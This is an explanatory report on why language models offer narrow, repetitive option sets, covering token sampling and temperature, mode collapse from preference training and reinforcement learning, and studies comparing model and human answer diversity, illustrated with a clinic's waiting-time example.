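# Premature convergence and selection bias in AI-generated options

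## What is an AI-generated option set, and how can it be too narrow?

An AI-generated option set is the group of alternatives that a language model produces for a person or another system to judge. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these programs for plans, product names, research hypotheses and possible diagnoses. A person or a model then reviews the options by comparing them and picking or rejecting them. Even a careful reviewer who works only from the list cannot pick an option that is missing from it.

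### One request, from question to list

Suppose the manager of a small medical practice types "Give me five ways to cut our clinic's waiting times." Waiting time can mean the days between a patient's call and the appointment, as in the research review by Ansell, Crispo and colleagues (2017), *Interventions to reduce wait times for primary care appointments*. It can also mean minutes in the waiting room. Grot, Kugai and colleagues (2023), in *Small Changes in Patient Arrival and Consultation Times Have Large Effects*, simulated a general practice where a patient arrived every 7.6 minutes and consultation lengths varied at random, and the longest individual wait passed 200 minutes. The two kinds of waiting need different remedies. *Outcome evaluation of technical strategies on reduction of patient waiting time*, from a hospital in northern Tanzania, attributes a significant cut in waits to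 electronic records, which would do little for a clinic whose appointments are fully booked. If a model picks one meaning without saying so, it rules out options for the other before it writes any.

Say the manager means days. The stock of known measures is fairly large:

- Open access scheduling, which leaves about half the day unbooked so that patients who call can come in the same day.
- Nurse practitioners, triage by nurses or doctors, telephone follow-up, email consultations and moving work away from doctors, all of which appear in the review by Ansell and colleagues.
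- A cap on the number of patients per doctor, and monitoring against a target, both from *Health care access from the rural perspective*.
- Clearing the backlog and then protecting enough new-patient slots to match demand. *Application of the STAT model for demand management* sets out a trial of this in specialist clinics in Melbourne.

Five items cannot cover all that, and nobody expects them to. What matters is how those five got there.

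### How a model writes the list

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. The model then computes new probabilities from the whole text so far, including what it has just written. If item 1 on the manager's list is "Offer same-day appointments", those words help determine item 2. This is an obvious way for fixation to occur, in which earlier ideas narrow later ones within a single session. The procedure also doesn't compare twenty measures and keep the best five, unless the model first writes out such a comparison.

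Many current models write at length before they give the list. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that this model's "thinking", the text it writes before its answer, is always on, and that the software leaves this text out of what it returns by default. The manager sees five items but not the drafting, where any narrowing may have happened.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous each draw is. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *s*, the software divides every score by the temperature *T*, and a standard formula turns the results into probabilities:

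p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(s(j) / T)

Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG* works this through for three candidate words:

| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more probable but doesn't change their ranking. Temperature also acts on tokens, not ideas, so a higher setting may turn "same-day slots" into "open slots" and leave the manager with the same measure in new words. In *The temperature parameter* (2026), a classroom demonstration from the University of New Mexico, a model suggests one unconventional name for a cat. It gave "Sir Whiskerflame", with small additions, on all three tries at temperature 0.2 and all three at 0.7. Six answers prove little, but they illustrate the problem.

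Many users can no longer change the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's developer interface rejects any temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on also return an error, while Google's Gemini silently ignores the setting.

The scores come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so a measure that writers mention often tends to score well. Post-training, which covers everything after that, teaches the model to follow instructions and earn high ratings or rewards. One common method has people rank two or more sample texts, then adjusts the model towards outputs like the ones they ranked higher. Raters may prefer familiar text even when quality is equal, which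 researchers call typicality bias. If they do, their rankings reward familiar answers.

The likely result is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model's probabilities often reflect real uncertainty just after pre-training, and that post-training damages this by pulling the model towards a single highly rated response. A model's default answer is the valid answer it gives most often when someone repeats the same request.

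### Two different ways to be too narrow

Premature convergence means settling on one option, or one small region of options, before adequately searching the alternatives. Selection bias in an option set is a systematic difference between the options on the list and the options that were available. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but the clinic can have either one without the other.

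A model can converge too early without producing a systematic skew across its lists. For example, it might fill each list with versions of whatever measure comes up first. One manager gets five kinds of telephone follow-up, another gets five ways to arrange nurse triage, and a third gets five variations on open access. Each list is far too narrow, but if the starting idea varies freely from one request to the next, every measure will appear about as often as it should over hundreds of managers.

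A model can consider dozens of measures and list five distinct ones, yet still offer too narrow a set if it draws them all from published evaluations. Ansell and colleagues accepted studies of any measure meant to shorten waits, but all eleven that qualified involved open access scheduling, and nine covered nothing else. Other measures were widely used but had barely been studied. In one of the two remaining studies, a survey covering 286 British clinics, 84% were moving work away from doctors and 78% were using the telephone for follow-up. All eleven studies also reported shorter waits, possibly because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no improvement. Even a thorough search of this literature would therefore tilt the list towards open access, though whether a particular model's list is tilted this way would have to be tested.

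A manager can often spot convergence by reading the list, because all five items are versions of the same idea. Selection bias can only be found by comparing the list with an outside inventory of options. Searching longer helps with convergence but may do nothing about selection bias if the model keeps searching in the same place.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 reasoning failures seen in models tracing faults in cloud software. It lists settling too soon on a single hypothesis and neglecting others separately from choosing evidence arbitrarily. The parallel with option sets is loose, since the second failure concerns evidence and not options, but it supports treating a search that stops early and a search over skewed material as separate faults.

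Groups of people have some protection against narrow option sets because their members know different things. A receptionist, a nurse and an accountant would probably start from different ideas about the clinic. This spread of knowledge across people is called knowledge partitioning. A single model lacks this protection because asking it three times draws on the same knowledge each time.

A model may still be able to produce an option that is missing from its answer. If the manager adds that the appointment book cannot change and that there is no money for staff, the model may well suggest telephone follow-up after all. The formal test of this, called cued recoverability, is whether a model produces a rarely given option once added facts rule out all the others.

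### A clash of names

Many machine-learning papers use "selection bias" to mean a model's tendency to prefer a listed option because of its position or letter. For example, a model answering multiple-choice questions may lean towards option A regardless of its content. Position and label bias is a clearer name for this tendency, which arises after the options are listed, whereas selection bias in this report arises while the list is being made. If the manager has a complete list and a second model recommends whichever measure is at the top, position bias has distorted the review. Shuffling the list would expose that bias, but it wouldn't help if a measure had been left out.

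### Putting a number on breadth

Breadth is the effective number of different valid options produced, as a share of all valid options. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, use it for puzzles whose solutions they can count, and compute it as

breadth = 1 / (B × sum of q²)

where B is the number of valid options and q is each option's share of the valid answers. The measure comes from ecology, where Mark Hill described it in 1973 as a way to express the diversity of species. A forest that is nearly all spruce has an effective number of species close to one, however many rare trees grow in the corners.

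If a problem has four valid options and 32 valid answers split 24, 4, 3 and 1 among them, the shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.094 and 0.031. Their squares add up to about 0.588, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement are the same. One divided by 0.588 is about 1.7, so the answers are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 1.7 options. Dividing by four gives a breadth of about 43%. All four options appeared, so a count of distinct answers would have given 100%.

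With B = 4 the scale runs from 25%, when every answer is the same, to 100%, when all four are equally common. Two equally common answers and nothing else give 50%. The measure has some quirks:

- It counts valid answers only. A model that gave thirty wrong answers and two different right ones would also score 50%, which is why Hou and Tang report breadth together with the share of answers that are valid.
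- Small samples pull it down. Even a perfectly even source, sampled 32 times over four options, would average only a little above 90%.
- It treats an even spread as ideal. A clinic manager might reasonably want the better measures to come up more often.

The largest obstacle for everyday requests is determining B. For example, nobody knows how many valid ways there are to shorten a clinic's waits, or whether nurse triage in person and by telephone should count as one way or two. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with a reference distribution suited to the task, but they concede that the result is only as reliable as the choice of reference.

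### Older forms of the same problem

Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, clearly showed that success with one method can make people settle on it early and overlook simpler ones. People had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill the largest, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works, but so does 23 minus 3. Most people who had done the earlier problems used the long method, while people who hadn't mostly found the short one. On a further problem where the long method failed, many of the practised group found no answer, though a single subtraction would have worked.

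In medicine, premature convergence is called premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis or plan before the evidence supports it. In 2005, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in internal medicine and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. They studied only known errors, so the finding doesn't show how often doctors settle early and are right. Hu and colleagues apply the term to language models and point out that a model can give a diagnosis despite having low confidence in it, because its training favours answering. A premature answer therefore doesn't prove that the model is overconfident.

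The term "premature convergence" has long been used in evolutionary computing. A genetic algorithm, a type of program John Holland popularized in the 1970s, keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones, recombines them and adds small random changes. If one decent candidate outscores the rest early on, its copies soon fill the population. Recombining near-identical parents yields near-identical offspring, so only the random changes can introduce anything new. The program stalls on a passable solution and misses a better one in a region it has stopped searching. To prevent this, engineers developed ways to keep the population varied, such as lowering the scores of candidates that are too similar. A language model writing a list has no population, but it does build each new item on the earlier ones. In both cases, keeping the options varied means spending time on candidates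 that look worse at first.

### When settling early does no harm

Early convergence is harmless if only one answer is correct and somebody can check it easily. Suppose the manager asks which day last month had the longest average wait, and the clinic keeps a log. The manager can check the model's answer against the log and try again if it is wrong. Both conditions matter. A patient's illness may also have a single correct diagnosis, but checking it might take a biopsy or several weeks of watching, and a wrong answer can do damage in the meantime.

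Hu and colleagues address the objection that users often want one best answer rather than a list. They accept that a single answer is the right aim for some applications, but reply that designers still need a trustworthy measure of the model's confidence to know when one answer is enough.

A middle case is a question with several correct answers, any of which will do, such as which free hour to use for a staff meeting. The default answer is fine for one manager. But Hou and Tang point out that many people put the same question to a few models, so a fixed default narrows the options they all see. This hardly matters for meeting times, but it might for measures to reduce waiting times, because different measures suit different clinics. If every practice in a region tries the same one, nobody finds out how the others would have done.

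## How narrow are the options that language models offer?

On most of the tests that researchers have run, language models offer a narrower range of options than people do. How much narrower depends heavily on the test, and published figures often mix up three separate quantities:

- **Repetition by one model** is how often the same model gives the same answer when someone repeats the request.
- **Agreement between models** is how often different models give the same answer.
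- **The gap between models and people** is how much more concentrated the models' answers are than those of a comparable group of people.

If fifty models each always named the same tree, and each model's tree was different, repetition would be total and agreement would be zero. If people nearly all named the same tree as the models, there would be no gap between models and people, however repetitive the models were. Repetition matters to a clinic manager who asks the same model twice. Agreement matters more if she asks a second model for a fresh view, and the gap matters if she is deciding whether to call a staff meeting instead.

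### One word at a time

The simplest large test, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), asked 105 models from more than twenty labs for one-word answers to 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", with each request repeated eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, "hammer" 95% of those about tools and "carrot" 92% of those about vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The median share for the top answer was 58%. Answers varied more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%.

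When asked to pick a word, with no category given, the models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%). The next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times. Of the 122 different words the models gave, "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text, so they weren't just repeating common words.

Pooled shares like these don't distinguish a model repeating itself from different models agreeing, but results for individual models can. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times, though gouda was not the usual answer. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, but DeepSeek v3.2 did so in only 7.

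Models that avoid the favourite also tend to give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers that weren't ketchup. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers. Asking for something less obvious may therefore just produce the same few unusual answers.

The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the effect. When Parikh removed it, oak still came first in 95% of the replies. Names were an exception. For a painter, the models usually gave Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

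Parikh compared the models with people using published lists from US undergraduates, who around 2004 had written down as many members of each category as they could. Across 20 shared categories, the most common first item on the students' lists made up 36% of first items on average, while the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers. Because each model answered eight times and each student once, he also repeated the comparison with one vote per model. On the 14 categories with full data, the top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

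The models also rarely gave some answers that were common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. This suggests selection bias as well as narrowness. In one category, countries, the people's answers were much narrower than the models'. 66% of the people named their own country, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

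Small changes in the wording of a request can change these numbers a lot. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers when the request was for "a gemstone" and 88% when it was for "a precious stone". If a researcher gave one wording to models and the other to people, much of the measured gap could come from the wording. To address this, Parikh reran six categories with the exact wording of the student lists, though on the earlier group of 44 models.

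### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Plans and product ideas run to sentences or paragraphs, which rarely match word for word. Researchers therefore usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

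similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

In the best-known study of this type, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. In the paper's main example, models wrote metaphors about time, which seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

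Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested these claims on 15 mostly newer models and on answers from 43 of the original models. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, and that alone raises their score.

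Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. The effect is real, but much smaller than a comparison with 0.11 suggests.

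The individual claims fared differently:

- **One model's answers are very similar to each other.** This measurement holds up. The newer models averaged 0.805. What it means is less clear, because an average of 0.8 could come from one idea in fifty wordings or from one dominant idea plus a few others.
- **The time metaphors form two clusters.** This fails. The river appears in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while the weaver appears in only 13.6% and 3.3%. The pattern is one dominant image followed by many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.
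- **Different models are hard to tell apart.** This survives in a weaker form. Among the 50 most similar answers to a request, Jiang and colleagues found about 8 different models. Completely distinct models would give 1, and completely interchangeable ones about 22.
- **Models are narrower than people.** *Artificial Hivemind* contains no evidence on this, because it has no human answers to the same requests. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might concentrate on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them as a baseline, because they suspected that models had written most of them.

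Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only changes to training can fix the problem, because the original evidence covered just one alternative. The two sides now disagree less than this list may suggest. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the two groups of metaphors only as regions that stand out on a flattened map, call the 0.11 figure a reference for scale, and present training as one remedy among several.

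### Why different measures give different answers

Embedding similarity reflects style as well as content. In a pilot, Parikh used embeddings to compare longer answers. Baidu's ernie-4.5 appeared to be the most unusual model, but only because it was wordier and formatted its text differently. When limited to one-word answers, it ranked in the more conventional half of the panel.

Embedding measures can also overstate the variety of ideas when a prompt changes a model's style. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of answers that nobody could assign to a single idea also rose, so the count of ideas is uncertain. More varied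 sentences may not give a reviewer more ideas to choose from.

Exact match avoids the problem of style but only works for very short answers. It counts "nurse triage" and "triage by nurses" as two options. It also treats oak and elm as no more alike than oak and baobab.

Sorting answers into categories by idea comes closest to measuring what a reviewer cares about, but somebody still has to decide whether in-person and telephone nurse triage count as one option or two. People can't sort millions of answers by hand, so researchers increasingly use a model. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to sort their metaphors, and they concede that no measure of this kind has yet passed a proper test against human judgement at the scale where people now use it.

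Scores from different embedding programs aren't comparable either. An average score of 0.41 is high in the study of product ideas below, but it would be very low in *Artificial Hivemind*.

### Puzzles and products

Puzzles with a known set of solutions avoid most of these difficulties. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, built 270 puzzles with three to eight correct answers each and gave them to 521 people and three models. In the main study, 104 people each tried 100 of the puzzles, and each model answered every one of these 100 times. The authors measured spread with normalized entropy:

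spread = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ k

Here k is the number of correct solutions and p is each solution's share of the correct answers. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all solutions are equally common. The 24-4-3-1 split from the earlier example, which had a breadth of 43%, scores 0.58 on this scale.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
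| Reach 24 with four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The gap is nearly absent for Gemini on arithmetic and very large for GPT on Sudoku, where the model gave almost the same answer every time. However, the table compares variation among 104 people with variation across one model's repeated answers. A single person who saw the same Sudoku 100 times, with no memory of it, might also keep choosing the same square.

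Wang and colleagues therefore also compared which solutions each group favoured. They used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. The distance was 0.32 to 0.38 between models and 0.45 to 0.54 between models and people. Any two models had the same most common solution on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, while each model matched people on 43%. Hou and Tang also found that models share default answers on logic puzzles.

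The study's design may have affected the models' scores. Their prompt asked for the first correct answer that came to mind, which probably encouraged default answers. In a separate set of puzzles, mirroring the board or highlighting some squares shifted the models' choices more than people's, so some of the models' apparent preference for certain solutions may be a preference for certain places on the board. Telling the models to answer as a human would, or raising their reasoning effort, did not consistently make their choices more varied.

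Product ideas are closer to what people ask models for. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas with 200 that MBA students had produced in 2021. The task was to propose a product that college students could buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same instructions as the students and another 100 when also given six good examples. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.221 for the students, 0.414 for GPT-4 with plain instructions and 0.428 for GPT-4 with examples.

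A model rephrased all 400 ideas to test whether GPT-4's uniform writing style explained the gap. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than the style. The gap ran in the same direction in all five datasets, though it was tiny (0.190 against 0.172) in the one where GPT-3 and Dutch students listed uses for everyday objects.

This also compares many people with one model, since 50 students took part in the original course. That is fair for a company choosing between a brainstorming contest and a chatbot, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is narrower than a single student. Starting afresh for each idea would not have helped the model, because ideas became much less diverse when Terwiesch and colleagues did this with the later GPT-4o.

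GPT-4's narrower set was also better on average. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and 35 of the top 40 ideas came from GPT-4. The higher quality might easily outweigh the loss of variety for someone who wants one good product to sell, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs to know what other options exist.

### Compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the variety of factual claims in language models' answers and Google search results. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621.

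Search results were therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's answers. A press article, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reports that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than search, but the same averages make it about 16% less varied. The true gap may be larger, because the search results could not always be adjusted for incomplete sampling as the models' answers were. On the other hand, the measure counts any distinct claim, including false or irrelevant ones. The comparison also uses forty web pages and 200 phrasings of the same question, which is more than most people would read or try.

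Wright and colleagues found that giving models passages from web pages to draw on made their answers considerably more diverse. But more diversity alone would not correct another problem they found, a skew towards what English Wikipedia covers. For topics tied to a particular country, they matched the models' claims to Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented for five of the eight countries, and the local version for none. The prompts were in English, so the result may not hold for prompts in Hindi or Portuguese.

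### Are newer models any broader?

The studies disagree on how steadily diversity has improved in newer models. Wright and colleagues found that it rose with newer releases between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar but less steady improvement. The students' ideas scored 0.773 for diversity, compared with 0.585 for the original GPT-4 and 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo a year later. Then o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495, largely because it kept proposing desk organizers. A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score.

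That last result seems to conflict with the strong agreement in the One-Word Census. The tasks may explain the difference, because "Name a tree" has an obvious answer, while a request for a new product leaves more room for models to differ. An average can also conceal gaps in coverage. Terwiesch and colleagues found that some areas the students had covered remained hard for the models to reach, even with 1,000 ideas.

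Other evidence shows no improvement, or a decline. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models than the original 2025 study did, but found about the same similarity among each model's answers. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers, in bits. One extra bit means the answers were half as likely on average. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which was the most conventional of all 105 models at 1.00, but some later ones were less conventional, such as Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. When Parikh compared models only with others of similar size, there was no clear trend across the six main families.

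These findings can all be true at once. A newer model might include a wider range of facts in a long essay than an older one, yet be more predictable in the first word it picks. The first choices probably matter more for a list of five options, though nobody has tracked such lists across model generations with a single measure.

Wright and colleagues found that larger models gave less diverse claims than smaller ones, so a newer model that is also larger may gain diversity from being newer but lose some from being larger. When Parikh switched off the reasoning that 25 models normally do before answering, their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. With reasoning on, 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers, so some of the apparent change between generations may come from companies turning reasoning on by default.

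## Why does training make one answer dominate, and can training prevent it?

Post-training can turn a model's mild preference for one answer into a strong one, even when the alternatives are just as good. Both raters' preference for familiar text and automatic rewards for correct answers can cause this. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from post-training and how much from pre-training.

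### How a small taste for familiar text adds up

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who rate answers. They assume that a rater's score for a text y has two parts:

score(y) = quality(y) + α × log p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is the probability the model assigned to the text before post-training, which stands in for how familiar the text feels. α is how strong the preference for familiar text is. If α is zero, only quality counts.

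Training on ratings usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model without one can drift into strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model for a given set of scores has a known form:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(score(y) / β)

Putting the rater's score into this formula gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

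If several options are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the original probabilities raised to a power above 1, then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model suggests one of three equally good measures to the clinic manager, and the power is 3:

| Measure | Before | Cubed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day slots | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
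| Nurse triage | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Telephone follow-up | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Telephone follow-up used to appear once in five requests and now appears once in twenty, although no rater thought it was worse. It could still catch up by being better, but its quality advantage would have to be three times as large as without the bonus.

A power of 3 requires α to be twice β, but β is often small, so α can be small too. If β is 0.1, an α of 0.2 is enough. In the standard model of pairwise choices, raters with that α would pick the likelier of two equally good texts about 61% of the time when it was ten times as likely as the other, a bias few people would notice in themselves.

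*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the bias appears in preference datasets, the collections of human ratings used for this kind of training. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tended to favour answers that were more probable under base models, which have had only pre-training, even when the answers were equally correct. Differences in correctness therefore can't explain the preference, but more probable text may also be clearer or better organized, which is a good reason to prefer it. The evidence that annotators favour more probable text is stronger than the evidence that they do so because it is familiar.

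Collecting more ratings would not remove the bonus, because if raters really have this taste, a more accurate estimate of their preferences will include it. Unbiased raters would not guarantee variety either, because the formula also magnifies small differences in quality. With β at 0.1, if one option scores 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about seven.

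### Why rewards favour the likelier of two correct answers

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model tries a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. No rater is involved, so typicality bias cannot enter at this step. But a common correct answer still becomes more likely relative to a rare one, because the model produces it more often and so is rewarded for it more often.

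Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Each answer has a score called a logit, and the softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, as in the temperature example with T set to 1. When training aims for the highest average reward, each logit changes in proportion to

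p × (reward − mean reward)

Take a puzzle with two correct answers and one wrong one. The mean reward is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the updates are:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward − mean | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Rare and correct | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.21 |

Both correct answers gain, but the common one gains more. If training continues in small steps until the wrong answer is down to 1%, the common answer reaches 90% and the rare one falls to 9%. That is less than half the rare answer's starting probability, even though it received full reward every time it appeared.

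Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse onto one answer unavoidable, even when all rewards are equal, but their equation doesn't support the equal-reward case. If every answer earns the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so no logit changes. Chance in sampling could still make one answer dominate, but that is a different mechanism. The pressure toward one answer also weakens as wrong answers disappear, so a real training run may end long before the rare answer is gone.

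In one of their experiments, a program moves across a grid towards two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of attempts and scores each against the group's average. The program found both endpoints early, but by the end of training it went to the 35-path endpoint nearly every time. Language may behave similarly, since an idea with many phrasings has more paths leading to it.

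### Where does the narrowing begin?

Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). The third stage is reinforcement learning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the training data. They compared three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that start from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length from examples written by two other models. The Instruct line learns to answer directly, from more varied sources. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages. On 15 tasks, with 16 answers per request, the average changes in embedding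 diversity were as follows, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when the narrowing happens. But Think and Instruct aren't independent, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's 38% loss of diversity is therefore a partial recovery from Think's 62% loss. This recovery suggests that training on more varied examples can restore some diversity.

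RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, which is evidence against the claim that rewards inevitably cause collapse. But RL-Zero models got only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics answers right on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. In the worked example above, most of the decline in the rare answer's share comes late in training, when few errors remain, so RL-Zero may not have been trained far enough to collapse.

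Some of the lost variety was incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained for following exact instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another. In creative writing, which has no correct answers, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

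They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by 32 percentage points on the hardest tasks, but variety hardly changed. In Parikh's census, by contrast, one-word answers became less conventional when he switched reasoning off. The tests differ in several ways. Parikh used models from many companies, while Karouzos and colleagues forced an empty reasoning section on models that had never been trained to answer without reasoning. The effect of reasoning may well depend on the model.

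In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models already favour certain answers before post-training. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four models at each stage of post-training. After fine-tuning, the average similarity among a model's answers was above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages added little. This is weak evidence on its own, because Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas. It also can't show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or revealed a preference the model already had.

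Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other topics, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Clear favourites appeared for all of these except hope, though no example had mentioned them. Next they added a single metaphor per topic to the training examples and counted how often its image came up in 100 answers:

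- When the added image was already the model's favourite, it made up 48% to 92% of answers.
- When it was the sixth most common, it made up 1% to 12%.
- When it was a food, as in "time is a sandwich", it never caught on. The model still chose a river for 48% of its metaphors about time.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a model's existing favourite but not introduce a new one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

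Fortier and colleagues also tested base models. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 used a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time. An opening that sounds like a chatbot can therefore make one answer dominate without any post-training. However, these models may have seen chatbot text during pre-training, a possibility the researchers raise for Qwen3. If they did, some of the favourites that seem original to these models could be copied from older ones.

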